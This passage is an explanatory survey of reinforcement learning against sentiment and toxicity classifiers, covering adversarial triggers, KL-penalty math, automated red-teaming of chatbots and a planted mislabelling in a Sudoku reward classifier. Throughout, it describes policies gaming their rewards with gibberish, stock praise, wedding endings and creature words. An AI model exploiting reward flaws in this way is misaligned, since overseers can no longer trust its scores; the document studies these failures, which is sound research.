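A trigger that works only on the classifier used to find it probably exploits a peculiarity of that classifier. If it also works on another classifier, it more likely exploits something both learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that image classifiers trained on separate samples of similar data tend to pick up the same fragile but predictive patterns, so an edit that exploits one of these patterns can fool all of them.

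Song and colleagues also tested their fluent triggers on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes words in order, and on IMDB, a second collection of film reviews, which are longer than those in the first.

| Found on | Tested on | Fall in accuracy, positive reviews | Fall in accuracy, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | BERT | 14 points | 51 points |
| BERT | LSTM | 41 points | 25 points |
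| Original reviews | IMDB reviews | 29 points | 18 points |
| IMDB reviews | Original reviews | 34 points | 30 points |

Every test shows some transfer. Transfer between sets of reviews is particularly informative because a rare word that went with one label by chance in the first set is unlikely to do so in the second. The falls of 18 to 34 points therefore suggest that part of the effect comes from associations common to film reviews. But the eight-word triggers above cut accuracy by 62 and 74 points on the LSTM they were built for, so much of their effect was probably specific to that model or its training set.

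Wallace and colleagues saw both effects in question answering. Removing any word from a trigger always weakened it on the original model. But removing some of the words from one trigger raised its success rate on an ELMo-based model from 50% to 73%. The removed words had apparently worked because of quirks in the original model.

Successful transfer doesn't always indicate a shortcut, though. Singla and colleagues' phrase "useless endurance useless" also cut an ELMo-based classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 32%, but any competent sentiment classifier should treat "useless" as negative.

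Gibberish can also transfer between models. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used two small language models to search for scrambled, symbol-filled versions of short passages that the models could still translate back. GPT-4o, which wasn't used in the search, answered 88% of questions about the scrambled passages correctly, compared with 98% for the originals and 61% for passages with their words shuffled and some symbols added. The scrambled texts differ from sentiment triggers because they kept many of the original words and the search aimed to preserve their meaning. But they show that text that looks like nonsense to people can still affect many models in much the same way. Transfer is therefore good evidence that an effect isn't a quirk of one model, but weaker evidence that it isn't a weakness many models share on text unlike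 their training data.

One proposed explanation for why triggers work is that the model represents them much as it represents meaningful text. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that nonsense triggers that made the model produce racist text lay close to racist sentences in its internal representation. But this finding came from a low-dimensional picture of the model's vectors, which may be misleading.

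### Shortcuts in ordinary reviews

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for shortcuts without a trigger search. The method starts with the words that matter most to a BERT sentiment classifier on real text. It then looks for words that matter on film reviews but not on restaurant reviews, such as "Spielberg", and checks whether replacing each with a near-synonym changes the prediction. On kitchen-product reviews, changing "bread" to "loaf" could flip a negative prediction to positive.

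Human raters judged only one of the 50 most important words in the film-review classifier to be a shortcut. The others were mostly words like "terrific" and "heartfelt", much like the words in a class impression. After the two filtering steps, 16 of the top 50 remaining words were shortcuts. But on kitchen reviews, 39 of the 50 most important words were shortcuts even before filtering, and many were brand names. How much a sentiment classifier relies on shortcuts therefore depends heavily on what it was trained on. Hiding the shortcut words during training raised accuracy on other kinds of reviews by only 1.4 percentage points at most.

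A newer method better separates correlations in the data from those the classifier uses. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns, such as the presence of "never", and kept those that correlated with a label in the training data. They then had a language model edit each pattern out of real examples while preserving the meaning, and a second model checked the edits. A pattern counted as a shortcut only if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six, but the method found no shortcuts for sentiment.

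That result is good news for newer sentiment classifiers, but it doesn't contradict the trigger experiments. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, while most of the triggers above came from older networks. They also looked for patterns in a sample of 5,000 training examples and dropped any that occurred too rarely. That step would probably have removed a name like "Fiennes", even if the classifier gave it a large weight. Rare words cause few errors in ordinary reviews, but a program that tries the whole vocabulary will find them.

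## Reinforcement learning against a sentiment classifier

A trigger search adds a few words to existing text. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write the text itself, so a weakness in the classifier can change how the model writes. Ziegler and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind with their Amazon-review classifier. They wanted to test a method for learning from human judgments, and they called the task "mock sentiment" because the classifier provided the judgments in place of a human.

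The policy was GPT-2, which had first been trained further on books so that it would write plausible fiction. The reward was the log-odds from the sentiment classifier, here called the reward classifier, which scored each 24-token continuation together with the 32- to 64-token excerpt before it. The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), and the main runs used two million continuations.

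### What the policy wrote without a penalty

When the classifier's score was the only reward, the policy learned to write gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues published two samples for each of three prompts, and all six contain practically the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", even though one prompt is about a woman's love for a man and another is about an aircraft that exploded. The mean log-odds of positive sentiment were about +8, which corresponds to a probability of 99.97%.

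The excerpt counts towards the score too, so these 24 tokens outweighed even a description of an exploding aircraft. They work much like a trigger, except that they come at the end of the text. This also explains why the policy stopped responding to the prompt. If one string scores very high after any excerpt, the reward gives the policy no incentive to write anything else.

"Easily" and "instantly" are plausible words of praise in a product review, so lexical shortcuts may account for part of the score. The string also resembles the class impressions that Singla and colleagues built by direct search. But nobody has reported how the classifier scores these words in ordinary reviews. The rest of the score may come from how the classifier responds to text unlike its training data.

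Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many continuations. They aimed for 30 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about ten trillion continuations. The samples became more varied and included the names "Liam" and "Chloe" and the phrase "Love this ride instantly tightly", but they were still gibberish and their mean score was the same.

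The gibberish policy had two separate faults. The classifier overrated the string, and the policy wrote little else. A better classifier would have fixed only the first. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy maximizing the average reward should put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly, the best policy would write the same thing every time, unless several texts tied for first place.

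### The KL penalty and its optimum

The usual remedy is to charge the policy for drifting away from the original language model. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives to a continuation $y$, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives to it, both for the same prompt. The penalized reward is

$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the classifier's log-odds and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a continuation 1,000 times as likely as it was originally, the charge is 6.9β. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the charge is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.

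Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, as an entropy bonus does. It keeps the policy close to text on which the reward is reliable. It also keeps the story coherent and on topic, which is part of the task but isn't covered by the reward, which measures only sentiment.

An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes clear why the entropy bonus wasn't enough:

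$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\rho(y)$$

The first term on the right, $H(\pi)$, is the policy's entropy. The second is the average log-probability that the original model gives to the policy's text, and it is very low for gibberish. An entropy bonus includes only the first term, so a policy can earn it by producing many different kinds of gibberish.

The penalized objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. The aim is to choose the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximize

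$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right]$$

while adding up to 1. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) confirms that $\pi^*$ is the only maximum by rewriting the objective as $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so any other policy does worse.

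Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For example, when β is 1 and the reward is the classifier's log-odds that the text is positive, the best policy's probability for each continuation is the original probability multiplied by the classifier's odds, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

### A happy sentence against gibberish

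Suppose a fluent, happy sentence has a log-probability of −30 under the original model and a reward of 4, while a string of gibberish has a log-probability of −100 and a reward of 8. All of these numbers are invented except the reward of 8. The log-probability of each text under the best policy is its original log-probability plus its reward divided by β, up to a shared constant.

| β | Happy sentence: −30 + 4/β | Gibberish: −100 + 8/β | More likely under the best policy |
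|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −26 | −92 | happy sentence, by about 5 × 10²⁸ to 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −20 | happy sentence, by about 10¹³ to 1 |
| 0.06 | 36.7 | 33.3 | happy sentence, by 28 to 1 |
| 0.055 | 42.7 | 45.5 | gibberish, by 15 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 170 | 300 | gibberish, by about 3 × 10⁵⁶ to 1 |

The gibberish and the happy sentence are equally likely when 4/β = 70, or β ≈ 0.057. Above that value, the gibberish is a negligible risk, and somewhat below it, the best policy hardly ever writes the happy sentence. The switch is abrupt because β divides the reward inside an exponential.

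A real policy samples from huge numbers of texts of both kinds, which shifts the threshold. If there were 500 million gibberish strings like this one for every happy sentence, their combined probability would be about $e^{20}$ times that of a single string, and the threshold would rise to 4/50, or 0.08.

Using log-odds as the reward also strengthens the incentive to produce gibberish. If the reward were the probability of a positive review instead, the happy sentence would score 0.982 and the gibberish 0.9997. Because the difference is just 0.018, gibberish would be favored only when β was below about 0.00025. The reward for turning a neutral sentence into a happy one would also shrink, but only from 4 to 0.48. The range of β that favors happy sentences over neutral ones without also favoring gibberish would therefore be much wider.

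### How far to let the policy drift

In practice, it is hard to pick β in advance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the original model. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the relative gap between the current KL and the target, clipped to the range −0.2 to 0.2, so each update can change β by at most 2%. If the policy has drifted too far, β rises and the penalty becomes stronger.

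One KL target was 10 nats. A policy that always wrote the gibberish in the example would have a KL of 100 nats, because the original model gives that string a log-probability of −100. Under a limit of 10 nats, the policy could write it only about a tenth of the time, and only if it otherwise stayed close to the original model.

A looser KL limit allowed a higher reward but produced less natural text. Ziegler and colleagues compared this trade-off with the best possible one for a small version of GPT-2, which they estimated by sampling many continuations from the original model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After training on two million continuations, the policies still earned clearly less reward than the estimated optimum at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap.

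The estimate was impractical at large KL values, where the reward was still rising. A string with a probability of $e^{-100}$ under the original model will essentially never appear in its samples, however much weight it would receive. The comparison therefore covers only the range where the text is still fairly natural, before it becomes mostly gibberish.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports figures for a similar trade-off. GPT-2 continued film reviews by 48 tokens, and a film-review sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The table gives averages over five runs for different KL targets. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability, which usually means the writing is less natural.

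| KL target | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Different two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.489 | 32.2 | 47,620 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 48,380 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 46,336 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 45,158 |
| No limit | 0.838 | 41.9 | 31,181 |

Removing the limit raised sentiment far more than loosening it did. The text lost about a third of its variety but didn't turn into gibberish. The policy learned to add stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. It continued a review of a bleak Ingmar Bergman film about war by repeating "Great Movie!" Another sample turned a plot about a missing wife into praise for a "wonderful family movie" about Christmas.

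Human raters also found these texts more positive, with an average sentiment rating of 3.10 for the original model, 3.58 for the policy with a KL limit and 4.36 for the policy without one. Coherence fell from 3.60 for the original model to 3.46 with the limit and 3.16 without it, compared with 4.13 for continuations written by people. The classifier's sentiment scores for this text were therefore largely accurate, but it didn't measure coherence or variety, which both declined.

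Several differences could explain why this policy stayed readable and the one trained on Amazon reviews didn't. It trained on at most 64,000 continuations instead of two million, and it learned in smaller steps. It also chose each token from the 50 most likely, which makes gibberish less likely, and its reward apparently couldn't exceed 1. No experiment has tested these differences one at a time.

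Restricting the choice of tokens doesn't prevent stock praise. Another training method in the same study limited the policy to tokens to which a recent copy of the policy assigned high probability. Without a KL limit, the policy trained this way had a sentiment score of 0.858 and produced 31,714 different two-word sequences, almost the same as with ordinary PPO. The restriction is a weak safeguard because the copy drifts along with the policy.

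### What labelers preferred

A KL penalty can keep text fluent, but the policy still learns to write what the classifier scores as positive. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by training another policy on human judgments. Labelers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations of a passage. The researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices and then trained GPT-2 against it.

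Labelers then compared the two policies on 1,024 passages, and in 77% of them a majority of three preferred the policy trained on human choices to the one trained on the Amazon classifier. The classifier had learned from far more examples, but they were product reviews, and a passage of fiction can describe a happy character without resembling a positive review.

The published samples fit this explanation. Some continuations from the classifier-trained policy sound like customer reviews, such as "I love that story. You should read it again." In another continuation, a character in a tense scene suddenly declares love for the "whole room". The policy trained on human choices was more likely to describe happy people.

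Seven of the nine published continuations from the policy trained on human choices contain a form of "smile", compared with two of nine from the classifier-trained policy and none from the original model. This suggests that training on human choices can also teach a policy to rely on a particular word, though nine samples are very few and a smile is a reasonable sign of happiness in fiction.

Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the 77% figure. The same pool of labelers supplied both the training choices and the final judgments, so the policy may have learned their quirks. Also, two labelers choosing among the same four continuations agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

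### A reversed sign

A programming error later produced text that was fluent and as bad as possible. While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have led to incoherent text, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy was trained for low ratings while still being kept close to natural language.

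In terms of the formula above, the target became

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\rho(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}.$$

The reward in this run came from human ratings, not from the Amazon classifier. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training, so they discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested that labelers should be able to stop a run when something is obviously wrong.

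The KL penalty kept the text fluent, as intended, but it does not depend on whether the reward points in the right direction. The case also shows that the reward model had learned a distinction clear enough for training to exploit in either direction, whereas the gibberish shows only what the Amazon classifier overrated.

### Every story ends in a wedding

A policy can also collapse onto one pleasant topic. The best-known example is a second-hand, unpublished account from when Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors, worked at OpenAI. Researchers there reportedly trained a GPT policy too hard, by accident, against a model that scored positive sentiment, and the policy steered the story to a wedding party whatever the prompt.

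The transitions usually made sense, but in at least one case the policy ended the original story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The scores, KL values and full set of samples are unpublished, so outside readers cannot check how often this happened or how weak the penalty was.

Christiano's explanation is that the sentiment model was a weak predictor and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding would get the highest score however the story began. He contrasts this with rewarding a model for doing what a user asked, where different prompts call for different answers.

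The formula for the best policy shows how a small preference could have such a large effect. For any two continuations $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Suppose a wedding scores 5, a family reunion scores 4, and the original model considers the reunion 1,000 times as likely in this story. If β is 0.5, the reunion is still 135 times as likely as the wedding under the best policy. If β is 0.1, the one-point difference multiplies the odds of a wedding by about 22,000, which makes the wedding 22 times as likely as the reunion.

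GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to argue that maximizing the penalized objective often requires a loss of variety. With a weak enough penalty, the best policy concentrates on a single kind of output, and a better training algorithm would only reach that policy more reliably. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* seems to say the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents such a collapse, but its proof shows only that every output the original model could produce keeps a nonzero probability. In the example with β at 0.1, the happy sentence is 10¹³ times as likely as the gibberish, so a nonzero probability may make no practical difference.

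GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that all sufficiently good outputs become equally likely under the best policy. This could reduce the overuse of weddings, since a reunion or a birth would presumably be good enough too. It would be risky with the Amazon classifier, because gibberish with log-odds of 8 would also pass the threshold and become more likely.

The gibberish and the weddings are both degenerate text, meaning high-scoring output that is nonsensical, repetitive or the same whatever the prompt. Both are also cases of over-optimization, because the score kept rising after the writing stopped improving. A perplexity test or a quick look at one sample would expose the gibberish. Detecting the wedding problem requires comparing the endings of many stories, because one story that ends in a wedding looks fine.

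A stronger KL penalty helps prevent both gibberish and fluent collapse, though it works less reliably against fluent collapse. The original model assigns gibberish an extremely low probability, so even a moderate KL coefficient penalizes it heavily. The model already gives some probability to a wedding or a line of stock praise, so the policy incurs a much smaller penalty for writing these more often.

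### Newer rewards that favor particular words

Developers still use sentiment classifiers as rewards, usually together with other measures. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) describes a model for mental health support whose reward has five components. A sentiment classifier and an empathy classifier each have a weight of 0.7 out of 4.8. Combining rewards limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting one classifier, but two components that both respond to warm wording may share a weakness.

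A reward can also favor emotional words because of how it counts them. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The reward compared the model's answer with a list of correct emotions, using a chart that groups related emotions. It did not penalize extra synonyms, and each extra word was another chance to match the list, so the model learned to give long lists of emotion words.

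Lian and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the reward by a penalty for long answers. One version of the penalty divided the number of emotions in the correct list by the number the model listed. If the correct list has two words and the model gives eight, the penalty cuts the reward to a quarter. This stopped the long lists and lowered performance only from 68.39 to 67.79. The fault was easy to fix because the scoring rule was explicit. A learned classifier has no such rule to inspect, so its developers first have to find out which words it favors.

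OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a sudden rise in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for its playful "Nerdy" personality. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher. This figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were. The answers may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean perturbation test. Still, the words became more common as training went on, as they would if the reward favored them.

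The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality that the reward was meant for. Mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks later training made this worse by reusing the model's own answers as examples. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model to avoid creature words.

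## Reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier

Developers train language models to lower a toxicity score so that the models write less abuse. Testers train them to raise the score, usually to find prompts that make another model write abuse. The two kinds of training fail in different ways, mainly because a low score is much easier to get than a high one.

Toxicity classifiers score almost any bland text close to zero. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026), a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, continued 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web used to provoke toxic text. The classifier Detoxify gave the continuations an average toxicity of 0.003, and even the highest-scoring tenth averaged only 0.02. A policy rewarded for low toxicity can therefore earn almost the full reward by leaving out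 the toxic parts and otherwise writing much as it did before.

How far it goes beyond that depends on the form of the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the toxicity probability and the KL coefficient β is 0.05. The formula for the best policy then raises the likelihood of a text with a toxicity of 0.001 by only 4% relative to a text at 0.003, but lowers the likelihood of a text at 0.9 by a factor of about 60 million relative to either. The result is roughly the original model without its toxic output. If the reward were instead the log-odds of being non-toxic, the likelihood of the text at 0.001 would rise by a factor of more than 3 billion relative to the text at 0.003. Training would then strongly favor the blandest possible text, or gibberish with an even more extreme score.

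### What detoxified models write

In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 with PPO, using a BERT model trained on Civil Comments as the reward classifier. They evaluated the results with Perspective. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used Perspective for both the reward and the evaluation. Their method, also called Quark, has the policy write many continuations and sorts them by score into five equal groups. The policy then learns to imitate all five groups, with a marker in front of each text to show its group. At test time, the policy is given the marker for the best group.

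A third result, for direct preference optimization (DPO), comes from *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025). DPO learns from pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model. In the table, toxicity is the chance that at least one of 20 or 25 continuations of a prompt scores as toxic, and variety is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

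| Run | Model and reward | Toxicity | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faal and colleagues | GPT-2 small, BERT classifier | 23.4% → 0.5% | 71–84 → 74–95 | no figure |
| Lu and colleagues, Quark | GPT-2 large, Perspective | 52.0% → 3.5% | 11.3 → 12.5 | 0.85 → 0.80 |
| Lu and colleagues, PPO | GPT-2 large, Perspective | 52.0% → 4.4% | 11.3 → 14.3 | 0.85 → 0.80 |
| *Learning Tractable Distributions*, DPO | GPT-2 large, ranked pairs | 25.4% → 2.6% | 25.6 → 21.6 | 0.87 → 0.76 |

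These figures are for non-toxic openings, except that Faal and colleagues measured perplexity on a separate set of openings about social groups. On toxic openings, Faal and colleagues' toxicity figure fell from 70% to 4%. The rows aren't comparable because the two sources for GPT-2 large give very different figures for the untrained model. I would put the least weight on the DPO row for the same reason.

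None of these policies collapsed into gibberish. Toxicity fell by about 90% with DPO and by more than that in the other rows, while variety fell by 6% with Quark and PPO and by 13% with DPO. Perplexity rose slightly in most cases but fell with DPO. That fall may not be an improvement, because predictable text has low perplexity. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that very low perplexity combined with low diversity often indicates repetitive text. It also reports that DPO made a newer model, Gemma-2B, much less toxic but less varied.

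Policies can still produce gibberish. When Faal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, four of their five published samples repeated a word fragment or phrase until the text ended, and three mentioned what "the government" or a "report" had said. Official announcements are rarely toxic, so a policy could plausibly end up imitating them. The reward was positive for non-toxic text and negative for toxic text, which suggests it was a raw score rather than a probability.

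Removing the penalty from Quark made little difference. Perplexity rose from 12.7 to 13.3 and variety stayed at 0.79, probably because Quark still trains the model to imitate a broad sample of its own writing. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best-scoring fifth, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose to 21.9 and variety dropped to 0.43, much greater losses than came with the earlier reductions in toxicity.

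How much variety a policy loses also depends on the training method. *RL-IF* (2026) compares a method called RINSE with an ordinary baseline at the same level of toxicity, and reports variety of 0.79 for RINSE and 0.72 for the baseline. Repeated four-token sequences made up less than 0.5% of the text in both cases.

### Avoiding a subject

Variety scores can't show whether a policy has stopped writing about a topic, because it could avoid every mention of religion, for example, and still use many different word pairs.

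Some samples from Faal and colleagues change the subject. Given an opening that seemed to lead to an insult, the policy with the KL penalty described an adviser "responsible for the team's budget". This continuation is fluent and harmless, and arguably what the developers wanted.

Human ratings give some evidence against widespread evasion. Raters compared Quark's continuations with those of the original GPT-2 and found Quark's more relevant and logical in 22% of pairs and less so in 14%, with no preference in the rest. But the openings in this test were non-toxic, so evading them would have done little to reduce toxicity.

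The bigger worry is that the classifier wrongly scores some harmless text as toxic. Suppose a harmless sentence about gay people scores 0.6 and a comparable sentence about something else scores 0.003. With the probability reward and β at 0.05, training makes the first about 150,000 times less likely relative to the second. A false positive in a website's filter removes one comment, but in training it can remove a whole subject from a model's writing. Faal and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which detoxification, mostly by other methods, made models worse at covering marginalized groups and at handling their dialects.

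Their remedy was to train the reward classifier to recognize which groups a comment mentions as well as whether it is toxic. The classifier then caught 90% of toxic comments, up from 71%, and a smaller share of the comments it flagged were false alarms. The policy trained against it had a low toxicity rate for every group tested, between 1.8% and 3.4%. However, a policy that changed the subject would also get a low rate, and perplexity on openings about religion rose from 71 to 95, much more than for any other group. The ablation compared classifiers trained with and without group recognition, but not policies trained against each, so it is unclear whether group recognition helped the policy.

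Developers can also change what the reward measures. *Text Detoxification* (2025) trains a model to rewrite toxic sentences and combines a non-toxicity score with a measure of similarity to the original meaning, so a polite sentence about something else earns less. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) gives a separate reward for each sentence. If $s_j$ is Perspective's score for the first $j$ sentences, then

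$$r_j = s_{j-1}-s_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j = s_0 - s_n.$$

The rewards add up to the same total as a single reward for the whole text, apart from a constant, but each sentence is penalized only for the toxicity it adds. The policy reached lower toxicity in fewer steps and produced more fluent text, presumably because training no longer penalized the harmless sentences around a toxic one.

### Training a model to provoke toxic replies

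Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated this by having one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They scored the replies with a classifier trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. Perspective had been inaccurate on this task, which they attribute to its ignoring the earlier conversation.

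Before reinforcement learning, 3.7% of the questions drew offensive replies. Training with the weakest KL penalty raised this to more than 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word. The reward was $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. This reward has no upper limit and triples from 2.3 to 6.9 as $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, so the policy kept earning more reward from questions that already worked. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

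This collapse can happen even when the classifier works correctly. The policy may have found a real weakness in the chatbot and stood to gain no extra reward for finding another. Either way, the result is disappointing for a tester who wants a list of different weaknesses.

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) saw a worse collapse in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. They trained a policy to write prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic text, with the reward coming from five classifiers together. The prompts turned into repetitions of two very common words, and a separate toxicity classifier flagged none of the completions. The policy may have exploited flaws in the reward classifiers, or training may have got stuck. When the researchers added a reward for prompts that differed from others in the same batch, the share of toxic completions rose to 31%, compared with less than 1% for unprompted text.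 Some prompts still repeated words and phrases.

A batch bonus doesn't stop a policy from returning to the same prompts later. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) rewarded the policy for writing prompts that differed in wording and meaning from all those it had written earlier in training. They also added an entropy bonus. Against three target models, the resulting prompts were more varied overall than those from earlier methods and drew at least as many toxic replies. A stronger KL penalty increased variety but made the prompts less effective. The entropy bonus alone did not make the wording more varied.

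A novelty bonus doesn't make the classifier more accurate. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a version of LLaMA 2 trained to avoid them. They print four of the replies in the main text, and all four read as polite but confused objections to the question. One, with a toxicity score of 94%, says the user can't become a doctor because the user is a language model. Another scored 85% for saying that children can't support their parents. The replies are wrong and somewhat patronizing, but few people would call them abusive. Four examples are too few to give an error rate, but they suggest that some of the 196 successes are classifier errors. A novelty bonus would also help a policy find more kinds of these errors.

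### A planted error that took over

It is hard to know exactly when a toxicity classifier is wrong. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using Sudoku. A completed grid is a string of 81 digits, and a program can check whether it obeys the rules. The policy received the first 36 to 80 digits and had to generate the rest.

The researchers trained the reward classifier on a million grids, half labelled valid and half labelled invalid. Among those labelled valid, they planted 500 invalid grids ending in 7, and no other grid in the data ended in 7. The classifier correctly classified 99.3% of held-out grids, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tested.

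After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. The average reward was above 0.8, which should have meant more than 80% were valid, but fewer than 15% were. A model trained to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right. The mislabelled examples did serious damage only when a policy was optimized for high scores.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several texts is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it also favors shortcuts. Suppose one in every 1,000 texts a model writes contains a lexical shortcut, and the classifier scores these texts above all others. Hardly anyone would notice the shortcut in ordinary output. But if the model writes $N$ texts and we keep only the one with the highest score, the chance that it contains the shortcut is $1-0.999^N$.

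| Texts to choose from | Chance that the winner contains the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Training repeats this kind of selection. If each round keeps the top-scoring tenth of the texts and the model learns to reproduce them, the share of texts using the shortcut rises from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then 100%, even though the classifier stays the same.

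The example assumes that the shortcut scores higher than every honest text. If honest texts sometimes score just as high, the shortcut spreads more slowly or not at all, so its spread depends on how extreme the classifier's errors are as well as how common they are. Zhou summarizes a proof by Kwa and colleagues that if very large errors are common enough, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the original model. Kwa and colleagues measured two reward models and concluded that neither made very large errors that often.

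Classifier errors matter less when selecting for low toxicity, because most texts that score near zero are harmless. Suppose 10% of a model's output is openly toxic and another 2% is hostile in a way the classifier misses. Removing the openly toxic texts raises the share of hidden hostility in the remaining output only from 2% to 2.2%. But the reward does nothing to remove that hostility, and the low score will make the problem look solved.

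### Natural shortcuts and attempted remedies

Pang and colleagues found similar failures without planting anything. They trained a classifier on expert annotations to spot errors in Chinese-to-English translations word by word, then used it as the reward for a translation model. Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as correct, and after training, more than three quarters of the translations contained one. In another run, the model favored the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the annotated data but was almost always marked correct. The model began writing that countries had "been able to conduct the evidence". BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning.

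They also trained a model to summarize several articles at once, rewarding it for including only what all the articles supported. More than 90% of the summaries were at most two tokens long. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so the classifier had not been trained to score summaries this short. The result resembles the bland text produced under a toxicity reward, since text with almost no content is unlikely to contain anything unsupported or toxic.

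All of these runs already included a KL penalty. In the Sudoku experiments, Pang and colleagues generally chose the penalty strength that gave the highest reward. This favors exploitation, so the results show that it can happen but not how often. But in a separate translation experiment, repetition remained a problem even with a strong penalty. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning a favored word would only lead the policy to another one. They discuss but don't test other remedies, such as training a second model to tell the policy's text from human text, or having people label the policy's latest output and retraining the classifier.

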